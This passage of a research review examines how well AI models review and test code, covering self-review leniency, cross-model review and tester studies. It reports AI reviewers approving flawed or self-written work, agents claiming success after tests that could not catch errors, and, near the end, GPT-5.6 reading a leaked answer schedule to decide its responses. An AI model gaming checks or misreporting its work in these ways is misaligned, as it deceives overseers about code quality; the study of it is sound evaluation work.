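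Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed an initial screen of 200 tests. The researchers ran these programs on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. Most of the failures came from one geometrical mistake. The specification requires checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many of the programs measured the circle that passes through all three points.

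These circles can differ. Take the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1). A circle of radius 2 covers all of them, but the circle through all three has a radius of 2.5. If the radius limit is 2.2, the points fit, but the faulty programs report that they don't. A reviewer that also assumes the circle must pass through all three points will check the formula, find it correct and approve the program.

Using different tools gave only limited protection against this error, because tools from different companies can make the same mistakes. Among pairs of programs that each failed at least once, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 34 of 52 pairs (65%) written by the same tool and 87 of 158 pairs (55%) written by different tools. The difference between these percentages is uncertain because they come from a single specification and only 21 failing programs, which belong to a few clusters.

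BOBA-Bench contains similar cases. When two models both failed somewhere in the same chain of 20 requests, their first failures fell on the same request 44.6% of the time, compared with an expected 5.4% if the positions were unrelated. Hard requests or faulty tests could explain that overlap. The request to make cleo's decorators stackable, on which GPT-5.6 broke them, is stronger evidence of shared mistakes. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1, Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8 failed the same two tests on that request, and Opus 4.8 did so in all eight of its attempts. Five other models passed on their first attempts, so the request could be done as written.

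### Why earlier studies found so little leniency

The GPT results in BOBA-Bench conflict with studies that found little favouritism after removing the signs of authorship. When Khullar and colleagues put patches in a user turn, models rated their own about as strictly as other models'. Barkhordar and Thapa found one clear self-preference for short programs, which mostly disappeared once they normalised the code.

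The tasks may explain much of the difference. Khullar and colleagues' models distinguished passing from failing patches almost perfectly when the patches appeared in a user turn. When a reviewer can see that a patch is wrong, a mild preference for its style or for the way it interprets the task won't change the verdict. BOBA-Bench's reviewers could barely distinguish correct code from incorrect code, so preferences like these had more influence.

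BOBA-Bench also shows a reviewer more of the author's work. Barkhordar and Thapa used short functions, but in BOBA-Bench the developers' own changes add a median of about 2,200 lines over a chain, so a project halfway through its chain can contain a lot of code by one author. Even with names removed from the history, the code still reflects that author's habits and its earlier choices about how the project should work.

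The studies also use different measures. Khullar and colleagues compared average ratings, while BOBA-Bench uses verdicts. A modest shift in opinion can change acceptance a lot if many cases are close. Suppose a reviewer's private scores follow a bell curve and it accepts everything above a fixed line. The GPT reviewers' figures then correspond to scores 0.7 to 0.95 standard deviations higher for their own code. If the standard deviation were one point on a ten-point scale, the difference would be less than one point. That is still more than the slight leniency in the earlier ratings, so the choice of measure is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

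Finally, the studies tested different models. The newest OpenAI model in either earlier study's main experiments was GPT-5, and all three GPT reviewers in BOBA-Bench are newer. Four of the seven other reviewers showed no clear leniency towards their own code, which agrees with the earlier work. The large effect may therefore be specific to recent OpenAI models, which were also the only strict reviewers. A strict reviewer has more room to make exceptions, so BOBA-Bench can't show whether the GPT models favour their own code more than the others do or whether their strictness just makes the bias easier to detect.

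### Separating a shared misreading from familiarity

BOBA-Bench's reviewers may have accepted their own code because they read the specification the same way each time, or because code in their own style looked right to them. In ordinary reviews, these causes occur together. An experimenter could separate them by rewriting wrong code in a different style without changing what it does:

| Wrong code under review | If a shared misreading causes the leniency | If familiarity causes it |
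|---|---|---|
| The reviewer's own code | Often accepted | Often accepted |
| The same mistake, rewritten in another model's style | Often accepted | Accepted less often |
| A mistake the reviewer wouldn't make, in the reviewer's style | Accepted less often | Often accepted |
| A mistake the reviewer wouldn't make, in another model's style | Accepted less often | Accepted less often |

The experimenter would have to run the original and rewritten programs on many inputs to confirm that they behave identically, including any mistakes. Measuring the reviewing model's perplexity on each version would show whether the rewriting had made the code less familiar to it.

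The experimenter would also need to know which mistakes the reviewer shares. Before any review, a new session of the same model could read only the specification and predict the correct output for inputs where the code fails. In the invoice example, the experimenter would ask for the total of three items at 1.02 euros. A prediction of 3.05 would mark the error as shared, and a prediction of 3.00 would show that the model can read the rule correctly. Asking several times would distinguish a stable misreading from an occasional slip.

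Correct programs should go through the same rewriting. If a reviewer accepts both correct and incorrect programs more often when they are in its own style, familiarity makes it more lenient. If it accepts only incorrect programs more often, familiarity makes it worse at finding errors.

A first attempt using BOBA-Bench's existing data would take less work. An analyst could look for requests on which the reviewer and another model failed exactly the same hidden tests, as with the decorators, and compare the reviewer's verdicts on the two implementations. If the reviewer accepted its own implementation far more often, a shared misreading would be an unlikely explanation. Roytburg and colleagues similarly compared identical wrong answers, but no one seems to have run either test on changes to whole projects.

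## Trials of review in a fresh session or by another model

BOBA-Bench's reviewers all worked in new sessions, so their weak discrimination doesn't show whether the session that wrote the code would have done worse. A developer can have a finished patch reviewed by the agent that wrote it, by a new session of the same model, or by a different model. A few trials compare these options directly.

### The same model in a new session

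The session in which a model wrote a patch still holds the history of the work, which may anchor the review by pulling later judgements towards earlier ones. The patch also appears in the model's own turn, which inflated the model's ratings in experiments by Khullar and colleagues. Reviewing in a fresh session removes both influences, but it also removes anything useful the model learned while writing the patch.

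Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this on 30 artifacts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in all. In a function for counting business days, for example, one error made the code check only for Sundays, so Saturdays counted as working days. The same model then reviewed every artifact three times under each of four conditions:

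| Review | What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New session, artifact only | The artifact | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, first review | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session with the request | The original request and the artifact | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | The whole conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

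Precision is the share of reported problems that match a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the review finds. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If an artifact has five planted errors and a review reports four problems, two of which match planted errors, the review's precision is 50%, its recall is 40%, and its F1 is 44%. A reviewer can't get a high F1 by listing every possible problem, because its precision would be very low. But F1 doesn't measure whether a reviewer would approve sound work, since every artifact here contained errors. Reporting a real bug that nobody planted also lowers the score.

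In the first version of the paper, Song reported that artifact-only review in a new session came first in all three runs. Song later re-examined the records, found that it had come first only in the first run, and withdrew the claim. Song also excluded one of the three runs of single same-session review. In that run, 92% of the problem descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, so they may not have been genuine model output.

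The new session's lead over a single same-session review would have been statistically significant if the discarded run, which scored only 19.4%, had been included. Without that run, the lead is 1.5 points and could easily be due to chance. The lead over a new session that also saw the request isn't significant either.

Only the new session's lead over a second same-session review held up, and that lead comes mostly from the first run, where the new session scored 37.2% and the second same-session review scored 18.7%. Over the other two runs, the lead averaged about one point. The model also tended to write in English in a new session and in Korean in the original one, while the matching program compared its findings with Korean descriptions. Asking the same session to look again does seem to be a poor use of a second review, because the second pass reported about as many problems as the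 first but fewer of them matched planted errors.

These results are weak evidence against fresh-session review, because the experiment leaves out the case where it should help most, when the conversation contains the reasoning that led to the error. The invoice conversation contains the misreading, but in Song's trial the model planted the errors in separate sessions, so the conversation behind each artifact contained no reasoning that had led to them. Khullar and colleagues found that the bias on code nearly disappeared when the model hadn't just written the patch. Their results are better evidence for starting a new session than Song's trial is, although they measured ratings of single patches and Song measured the errors found in a full review.

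### A second model on the same artifacts

A follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help* (Song, 2026), gave the same artifacts to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and to two older Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1, at about 32%, but it wasn't significantly ahead of a new session of Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 24% and 27%, no better than Claude reviewing in its original session. A different model therefore doesn't help much if it is a weak reviewer.

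The averages combine opposite results for code and prose. On the ten code artifacts, a new Claude session scored 40.7%, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4 with the original request and 29.8% without it. On the ten tutorials, Claude scored 24.5% and GPT-5.4 more than 40%. Ten code artifacts are too few to establish that a model reviews its own code better than another model does, but the results don't support the view that another model does it better.

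Using a different model changed which errors a review found more clearly than starting a new session did. Song measured the overlap between two reviews as the number of planted errors both found, divided by the number at least one found. Two new Claude sessions overlapped by 52% on average. A new session and the original session overlapped by 60%, so removing the conversation didn't noticeably change which errors Claude found. The overlap was lower between Claude and GPT-5.4, at 46%, and between Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 37%.

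Pairing reviews from two different models is useful because the models find partly different errors. In the first run, a new Claude session and a GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two new Claude sessions found 42.7%. Across other combinations of runs, mixed pairs found 45% to 57% and Claude pairs found 30% to 43%.

The mixed pair may have beaten the Claude pair mainly because GPT-5.4 was better at finding these errors, so this is not yet evidence that the difference between the models caused the gain. In that first run, GPT-5.4 alone found 42.7% of the errors, as many as the two Claude sessions together. Two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52.4% on the artifacts where both reviews worked, compared with 56.6% for the mixed pair, a difference that could be due to chance.

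A different model also makes mistakes of its own. By a rough keyword count, 187 of the other models' 1,995 unmatched findings came from gaps in their knowledge, and most of those were claims that a tool or feature in the artifact didn't exist. Giving the reviewer access to current documentation should prevent some of these mistakes, especially when the reviewing model is older than the model that wrote the artifact.

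### Claude reviewing Codex, and the reverse

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured whether review improves the final code. The trial used 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems with hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, running in Codex, each wrote solutions, then reviewed its own and the other's. The reviewer received the problem and the draft in a new prompt, so the self-reviews were fresh-session reviews. It couldn't run anything and had to return a final program, either the original or a corrected one.

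| Writer | Reviewer | Pass rate before review | Pass rate after review | Failing drafts fixed | Passing drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

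GPT-5.5 repaired nearly two-thirds of its own failing drafts without outside help, more than research on self-correction would suggest. Some of these repairs may have been trivial. In at least one case, Claude repaired a GPT-5.5 draft only by removing formatting marks that had stopped the grading program from reading the solution. Xiang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5 leaves more mistakes that a quick reading can catch because it checks less as it writes. It took 38.5 seconds per problem, compared with 86.2 for Claude.

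The share of drafts that already work largely determines whether a review of this kind pays off. If *p* is the share that pass, *f* the share of failing drafts that the reviewer fixes and *b* the share of passing drafts that it breaks, the pass rate changes by

(1 − *p*)*f* − *pb*.

When GPT-5.5 reviewed its own drafts, it fixed 64% of the failing programs (*f* = 0.64) and broke 7% of the working ones (*b* = 0.07). On drafts with a pass rate of 91.4%, a reviewer with the same rates would lower the pass rate by about one point, because there would be few failing programs to fix and many working ones to break. GPT-5.5 lowered the pass rate of Claude's drafts by more than that, because it fixed a smaller share of the failing programs and broke a larger share of the working ones. In one case it replaced a working method for finding a moving median with one that failed.

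The prompt probably made this worse, because it allowed the reviewer to return the original but didn't include an instruction to decide first whether the draft needed changing. A reviewer that only reports problems can't break a working program itself, although the author may still break it by acting on a false report.

### Ability and independence

Claude is much better than GPT-5.5 at these problems, so its success with GPT-5.5's drafts isn't clear evidence for review by a different model. Working alone, Claude solved 106 of the 116 problems, two more than when it reviewed GPT-5.5's drafts, at about half the cost per problem. A developer with access to both models would have done better to have Claude write the code.

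The four combinations allow a rough estimate of what independence added. Let *P*(writer, reviewer) be the pass rate after review, with C for Claude and G for GPT-5.5. The average advantage of using a different model is

*I* = ½ [*P*(G, C) + *P*(C, G) − *P*(G, G) − *P*(C, C)].

Each model appears once as writer and once as reviewer on both sides of the subtraction, so a general advantage in writing or reviewing cancels out. The result is ½ × (89.7 + 82.8 − 84.5 − 91.4), or −1.7 percentage points (two problems out of 116), which gives no sign that independence helped. The estimate is crude because reviews of Claude's drafts could add at most 8.6 points, and a larger or more balanced trial might find a benefit.

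A study outside code review included many more models and did find one. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off*, tested 37 open models on nine sets of questions, including maths, logic puzzles and factual knowledge. Models judged whether answers were correct when the answers came from themselves, from other models in their family, or from other families. Lu and colleagues measured the benefit of checking as

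gain = (share of accepted answers that are correct) − (share of all answers that are correct).

The gain from a checker is the improvement a user would get by asking for new answers until the checker accepts one. This gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and usually largest when they checked answers from another model family. When the checker was a different model, the more similar the two models' written solutions were, the more often it accepted a wrong answer. Shared errors could explain this, as could a tendency to judge familiar reasoning as sound.

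Stronger models gained more from checking other model families' answers, but not from checking their own. Part of this difference arises because checking raises accuracy less when most answers are already correct. Suppose a checker accepts 95% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. If half the answers are correct, about 70% of the accepted ones will be, a gain of 20 points. If 90% are correct, about 95.5% of the accepted ones will be, a gain of only 5.5 points. A strong model's own answers are mostly correct, while the answers it checks from other families include those of much weaker models, so its gains would differ even if it judged both equally well.

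That can't be the whole explanation, because stronger models also accepted a larger share of the wrong answers when those answers came from themselves or their model family. But a strong model's wrong answers come from the questions it finds hardest, and Roytburg and colleagues showed that the effect of this difficulty is easily mistaken for bias.

Lu and colleagues also found that newer models often check their answers while writing them, which may make a separate self-review less useful. Models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families wrote phrases such as "let me check" in 96% and 73% of their solutions, compared with 1% to 2% for two older families. This explanation fits Claude Opus 4.7's results on LiveCodeBench, where reviewing its own drafts raised the cost by 72% and left the number of correct programs unchanged.

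For code, a reviewer's ability has had a larger and more reliable effect than its independence. Using a different model makes the most sense when it is at least as capable as the model that wrote the code, or when it serves as a second reviewer, since its findings are useful even if they only partly differ from the first reviewer's.

### AI reviewing AI on GitHub

In practice, most AI reviews of AI-written code come from the same product that wrote it. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, searched public records from January 2024 to April 2026 for pull requests, which are code changes proposed for review before a project accepts them. They found 2.8 million by coding agents, of which 248,641 had at least one AI review. The product that wrote the change reviewed 208,145 of these, and a different product reviewed 45,269, including some that received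 both kinds of review.

GitHub's Copilot accounts for 80% of the same-product reviews, so the overall figure mostly reflects how people use Copilot. Claude Code reviewed only 10 of the 2,052 Claude Code pull requests that had an AI review. These are minimum counts, since many agents leave no identifiable trace.

Four bots reviewed enough of both kinds of work to compare. Three of them left 58% to 65% more comments on their own product's pull requests:

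| Reviewer | Comments per pull request by other products | Comments per pull request by its own product |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 1.49 | 2.35 |
| OpenAI Codex | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Devin | 1.09 | 1.80 |
| Amazon Q | 4.94 | 8.08 |

Comment counts can't show whether Copilot is stricter with its own pull requests, as these averages suggest, unless we also know how many defects there were to find. Suppose a bot's own pull requests average eight defects each and it flags 30% of them, while other products' pull requests average 2.5 and it flags 60%. It would leave an average of 2.4 comments on its own pull requests and 1.5 on the others, close to Copilot's real averages, despite being half as likely to flag a defect in its own work. Comments may also concern minor points, so a reviewer can leave ten about variable names and still miss a bug.

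The pull requests differed between agents. CodeRabbit, which only reviews code, labelled 35.0% of its comments on Claude Code's pull requests as suggestions for restructuring working code, compared with 10.5% on Copilot's. CodeRabbit wrote none of this code, so favouring its own work can't explain the gap. The gap may reflect the size of the changes, the programming languages or the kinds of project that use each agent. The higher averages for the other three bots also come mainly from a small number of pull requests with very many comments.

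A "same-product" review also isn't necessarily a model reviewing its own code, because one product may run several models. Two products may run the same model, so a review by a different product may still be a model reviewing its own code. The 4,773 pull requests that received both kinds of review would allow a fairer comparison, because both reviewers saw the same change, but someone would still have to establish which of their comments were right.

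### What companies report about separate reviewers

Companies that build coding agents have published case reports on how they use separate reviewers. Each report describes what worked in one system, usually without a control group, and the companies sell the products involved.

In an engineering post from March 2026, Anthropic describes agents that confidently praised their own mediocre work, particularly in visual design. Having a separate agent review the work didn't by itself remove the leniency. Early versions of the reviewer found real problems but then justified approving the work anyway. An engineer repeatedly read the reviewer's logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and changed its instructions in response. Making the reviewer stricter this way was much easier than making the original agent critical of its own work.

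In the finished system, one agent planned an application, another built it, and a third, the reviewer, tested it by clicking through the running program. Before each stage, the builder and the reviewer agreed on criteria for completing it, and one stage had 27. Asked to build a tool for making simple video games, the system produced a playable game, while a single agent produced one in which nothing responded to the controls. But the system cost more than 20 times as much and had a planner and a far more detailed specification, so it's impossible to tell from this comparison how much the reviewer contributed. With a newer model, the engineer found the reviewer unnecessary for tasks the builder could do reliably alone, though it still helped with harder ones.

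GitHub's Rubber Duck agent, announced in April 2026, used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to criticise the plans, code and tests of an Anthropic Claude model. On a benchmark of difficult programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with this reviewer closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and the larger Claude Opus 4.6. The gain in tasks solved is smaller, because the figure is a share of that gap. If Opus solved five percentage points more tasks than Sonnet, for example, the gain would be 3.7 points. GitHub reports an improvement of 3.8% on the longer and more complex problems. It didn't report a trial with a second Claude session as the reviewer, so the gain could come from having any review at all.

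A month later, GitHub (2026) added Claude reviewers for sessions that use a GPT model and upgraded the reviewer for Claude sessions to GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 made Claude's code worse on LiveCodeBench, but in that test it had to return a finished program. GitHub's reviewer can read the project but can't edit it, and the main agent decides what to do with the criticism, according to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*.

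*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) describes how OpenAI uses the same model, Codex, to write code and to review every internal pull request. More than 80% of developers' reactions to the reviews were positive. These reactions show that developers found the reviews useful, but they can't reveal bugs that both the developer and the reviewer missed. Reviews were also significantly better when the model could see the whole project rather than only the changed lines.

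### What to give a reviewer and what to withhold

The reviewer needs the specification. Someone who sees only the invoice function will find code that adds the prices and rounds the total to five cents, which is sensible for a shop. The code is wrong only because the specification says to round each line. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that without an outside specification, even a reviewer from a different model family is "checking code against code, not code against intent".

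Song's results seem to suggest the opposite. New sessions did slightly better without the original request, and withholding it also raised the two Gemini models' scores by two or three points, but none of these differences is statistically reliable. The request was also not needed to spot many of the planted errors, such as a contradiction within a tutorial or a business-day function that counts Saturdays.

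A plan can be part of the specification. In a teaching example from Anthropic, a reviewer objects to a web page that requests fresh data every time it redraws. The reviewer can object only because it has read the project's plan, which requires the page to store the data since the service accepts just 50 requests a second. But if the author wrote the plan and nobody checked it, the plan may contain the original misreading. A reviewer told to check the invoice function against "round the total to five cents" would correctly report that the function complies. It is safer to give the reviewer the user's own words, along with any decisions a person has approved.

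The reviewer should also have the whole project and a way to run it. The changed lines alone can't show that another file still depends on something the patch removed. Running the code lets the reviewer try cases the author never considered, though it doesn't guarantee a good verdict, as BOBA-Bench showed. The author's tests are worth including if the reviewer checks their expected results against the specification.

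The conversation that produced the code is the most important thing to withhold from a reviewer. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code recommends a reviewer that sees the changes and the criteria but not the reasoning behind the changes. A summary that says the work is complete and tested is also best withheld, since even a comment containing the words "correct code" made GPT-4o accept more wrong programs. Earlier reviewers' verdicts are best left out at least at first, because the second review may repeat them. Removing the author's name is easy but probably matters less.

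Withholding the history also hides any good reasons the author had for odd-looking code. A developer can compromise by collecting the reviewer's findings first and then letting the author answer them with evidence, such as a command and its output. Keeping the original list helps, because a reviewer that yields too easily may drop a valid objection as soon as the author disputes it.

The reviewer's instructions affect how many false alarms it raises. Anthropic's documentation warns that a reviewer asked to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound, and advises limiting it to problems that affect correctness or the stated requirements. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers* (2026) reports that more elaborate prompts, such as those that ask for an explanation and a proposed fix, can make a model more critical of correct code. A reviewer should therefore be free to report that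 it found nothing, and should name a specific input or requirement for each problem it reports.

GitHub can also count an AI reviewer's approval towards the number a project requires before it accepts a change, which the team may not intend. Anthropic's course therefore recommends requiring approval from the code's designated owners, so that an agent and its AI reviewer can't merge a change without a person.

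## Trials of tests, outside feedback and independent re-derivation

Running code can settle questions that reading it can't, but only if someone knows what the code should return. In the invoice example, the agent ran a test and still missed the mistake because it had worked out the expected total from its own misreading. Better checks need an expected answer from another source, such as tests written by another agent, a message from someone who has tried the program, or a second solution derived independently.

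### Passing one's own tests

Cuadron and Gupta examined what agents had done before each of 55,487 submissions in BOBA-Bench. Agents had run tests before 97% of them. Submissions that followed a passing test run failed hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions.

Passing runs came before 59% of the wrong submissions. Together, these figures imply that they also came before about 61% of the correct ones. A passing run therefore multiplied the odds that the code was correct by only 0.61/0.59, or about 1.04. In the earlier example of a strong and a weak model, a passing test doubled those odds, which now looks too high.

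One reason is that agents often run tests that can't detect the mistake. In 184 of 300 silent misses sampled from earlier runs, the agent's last test run had passed and the agent claimed success. In 93 of those 184, the last test run used the project's existing test suite, which may not cover a new feature. In the other 91, the agent had run its own script or a selection of tests.

Tests that models write from the specification alone, before seeing any code, have a different problem. As mentioned earlier, correct code often doesn't pass them. Cuadron and Gupta also ran these suites against wrong implementations of the same requests:

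| Model | Suites that the correct code passed | Suites that the wrong code failed | Projects with wrong code to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56% | 13% | 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42% | 84% | 20 |
| Kimi K3 | 36% | 69% | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 30% | 51% | 10 |

The correct code failed 44% of Fable 5's test suites, while the wrong code failed only 13%. The figures for wrong code are rough because they come from very few projects. The figures for correct code are firmer and show how often these tests would have raised a false alarm. An agent that trusts such a suite may change correct code to meet a requirement that nobody set.

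### Tests that copy the code

When a model reads faulty code before writing tests, it may take the fault for intended behaviour. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, call the result a misguided test, which passes on the faulty code and fails on the corrected code. In one example, a Java method should return "true" whenever two texts have the same characters, but the faulty version returned "false" if the texts were different types of object. A model that had seen this version wrote a test that expected "false".

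In one study, researchers gave 11 models 318 methods from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in open-source projects. The models wrote many more misguided tests, and fewer tests that exposed the bug, when given the faulty code than when given the corrected code. The models hadn't written this code, so authorship bias can't explain why they copied its mistakes.

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) studied models that test their own code. They had five models solve tasks from three collections of Python problems and kept the wrong solutions that failed no more than half of the reference tests. The models then wrote tests under several conditions. A test suite counted as detecting a fault if at least one of its tests failed on the wrong solution and passed on a correct one.

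Tests written from the task description alone detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the faulty code in the same conversation. In another condition, the model saw the description and the faulty code in a new conversation. The table shows how many percentage points each model's detection rate fell in the two conditions that included the faulty code, compared with seeing the description alone.

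| Model | Code shown in a new conversation | Code in the model's own turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 18.2 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 12.9 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 | 7.9 |

The two columns are nearly the same, so the damage came from seeing the code, and whose turn the code was in made little difference. In the rating experiments by Khullar and colleagues, by contrast, moving a patch into the model's turn changed the model's rating of it a great deal. A new session therefore protects a tester from the code's mistakes only if it leaves out both the code and the conversation.

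Tests written after the code often reached the faulty behaviour but expected the wrong result, as the agent's invoice test did. Common measures of test quality can't detect this. Line coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, was between 95% and 99% whether the tests were written from the description alone or after the code in the same conversation. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) likewise reports that coverage is a useful guide to bug detection when models write tests from correct code, but not when the code contains the bug.

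Asking the model to think more didn't solve the problem either. When Konstantinou and colleagues had Claude Haiku question and revise its tests, it wrote 7,789 tests instead of 4,374, but those tests still detected fewer faults than the ones it wrote from the description alone.

Even the better method missed three quarters of the faults. The researchers had chosen the hardest fault to expose for each task. Each model had also made its mistakes while reading the same description it used to write tests, so it may have misread it again. The study doesn't report how many tests would wrongly fail correct code, which a developer without a reference solution would also have to deal with.

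For projects with no written specification to test against, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen had the model describe what a method was meant to do, then write tests from that description without the code. This produced fewer misguided tests and exposed more bugs. Adding the description but keeping the code in the prompt helped much less. A description based on faulty code can still repeat the fault, so a user's own specification is a better starting point where one exists.

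### A second agent as the tester

In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) compared an agent's tests with those of a separate tester. Claude Sonnet 5.5 worked from written specifications to build three small services for storing documents, booking rooms and lending equipment. Its finished programs were correct in all 15 runs, so the researchers measured how many of 46 planted faults each set of tests caught.

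| Tester | What the tester saw | Planted faults caught | Tests that fail correct code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | The specification and its own code | 85.1% | 0.6% |
| Same model, new session | The specification | 90.6% | 1.9% |
| Same model, new session | The specification and the code | 93.7% | 1.0% |
| Same model, new session | The specification first, then the code | 95.4% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | The specification first, then the code | 85.1% | 2.3% |

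In the main comparison, the tester that saw the specification before the code caught 11 faults more reliably than the builder did and one less reliably. The two did equally well on the other 34. One fault tied a key for preventing duplicate payments to a login session instead of to the user. The builder had written this part correctly but never tested it, so a later change could have broken it unnoticed.

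This comparison favours the separate tester, which, unlike the builder, got a second round of work and saw up to six altered versions of the program that its tests had failed to catch. The tester that saw only the specification is a fairer comparison, and it led by 5.5 points. Some of that lead may still come from the second attempt at writing tests rather than from the tester being separate.

Seeing the code helped here but hurt in the study by Konstantinou and colleagues, probably because the builder's code here was correct. Reading it could draw attention to cases worth testing without leading the tester to copy a mistake. Since a tester doesn't know in advance whether the code is correct, it makes sense to write tests from the specification first and add others after reading the code.

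GPT-5.5 caught fewer faults than the new Claude session. Because Sion and April used only one model from another company, they couldn't separate the effect of independence from that of ability. The trials of cross-model review had the same problem.

Testers that started from the specification also raised at least one question about an unclear requirement in 91% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left five points open in one specification, including whether uppercase and lowercase letters outside the basic Latin alphabet should match. Claude testers that started from the specification often asked about case matching, and the builder never did. Such questions let the user correct a misreading that more testing might only repeat.

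A low rate of faulty tests can still cause many false alarms. If 0.7% of tests are wrong, a suite of 100 has about a 50% chance (1 − 0.993<sup>100</sup>) of containing at least one wrong test. In the trial, blocking every program that failed a test would have blocked correct programs in 8 of the most thorough tester's 15 runs.

The figure was 14 of 15 before the researchers fixed a mistake in their software, which had run some tests without the inputs they needed. One builder spotted the mistake, replied that the failures came from the way the tests had been called, and left its correct code alone. Letting the builder answer with evidence is therefore useful, provided that someone else decides whether the answer is right.

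### One message that the work is wrong

Few users will write a test for every request, but many will notice when something doesn't work. Cuadron and Gupta measured how much it helps an agent to be told only that. Whenever hidden tests were failing after a request, they gave the agent one chance to repair its work before the next request. The agent saw the original specification again, with an instruction not to change any tests and a message that external verification had failed, but no information about what was wrong.

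Over ten models, this raised the average share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. The gains varied widely:

| Model | Chains completed, no message | Chains completed, with message | Chains with broken behaviour, no message | Chains with broken behaviour, with message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 46.4% | 68.6% | 31.8% | 35.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.8% | 63.9% | 42.1% | 46.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.8% | 73.9% | 21.1% | 25.7% |
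| GPT-6 Astra | 51.1% | 53.9% | 35.0% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | 45.7% | 46.8% | 43.2% | 47.9% |

The last two columns show the drawbacks of repair. An agent repairing one thing sometimes breaks another, and the share of chains in which a working test broke rose by 3 to 9 points. Repairs also added between 47 and 294 model calls per chain.

The three GPT models gained only 1 to 4 points, while the other seven gained 6 to 22. The GPT models gained much more in an earlier version of the experiment, in which the message arrived in the same conversation as the original work. There, GPT-6 Astra's completion rate rose from 52% to 68% and GPT-5.6's from 44% to 59%. The two versions count completed chains differently, so the gains aren't strictly comparable. Still, the contrast suggests that the original conversation is useful for a repair, even though it can bias a review. An agent in a new conversation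 has to work out how the code fits together before it can fix it.

The improvement came from the message rather than the pause or the extra conversation. In the earlier comparison, starting a new conversation on the same broken code without the message didn't help. With it, the five models in the earlier version repaired 29% to 45% of their silent misses in one round. The next request failed 3% to 12% of the time after a successful repair and 23% to 31% of the time after an unsuccessful one. Part of that gap probably exists because the mistakes that agents manage to repair are less serious.

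### Saying what is wrong

Repeating a bare rejection message helped less and less. GPT-5.6 had repaired 30% of its misses after one round, 44% after three and 54% after eight. Kimi K3 had repaired 31%, 48% and 59% after the same numbers of rounds. When the message also named the failing tests, GPT-5.6 repaired 46% and Kimi K3 47% in one round, about as many as after three rounds of bare rejection.

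Naming the tests mattered even more in new conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 45% of its misses in one round when given the names. With only a rejection, it repaired 17% after one round and 29% after four. GPT-6.1 repaired 37% with the names, and 13% after one round and 14% after four without them. Agents given the names also broke working behaviour more often, in about 12% of cases compared with 5% to 7%, probably because they changed more code.

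The agents never saw the tests, but a test name such as "test_argument_decorator" shows where to look. A user can often give more detail. For example, the report "Three items at 1.02 should come to 3.00, but I get 3.05" includes an input, the right result and the wrong one. An agent that had misread the rounding rule could use those numbers to find its mistake.

### False alarms

Users are sometimes wrong, so Cuadron and Gupta also rejected correct work at random. In the version with one continuous conversation, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra resubmitted their code unchanged after only about 1% of more than 4,400 such rejections. In about 97% of cases, they changed the code and it still passed its hidden tests. Their changes broke it in fewer than 2%.

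In the earlier experiments on quiz questions, models gave up correct answers under pressure. A coding agent also gives way, but it can do so by adding a check or tidying a function, without changing the behavior that the hidden tests measure. Its willingness to make changes is therefore weak evidence of whether the complaint was justified.

An accident in the first run provided a small test of what would make an agent keep its work unchanged. The schedule of true and false alarms was in a folder that the agents could open, and GPT-5.6 read it in 13% to 19% of attempts. After reading it, GPT-5.6 resubmitted its work unchanged far more often. The researchers then sealed the folder and repeated the run. The figures above come from the repeat run.

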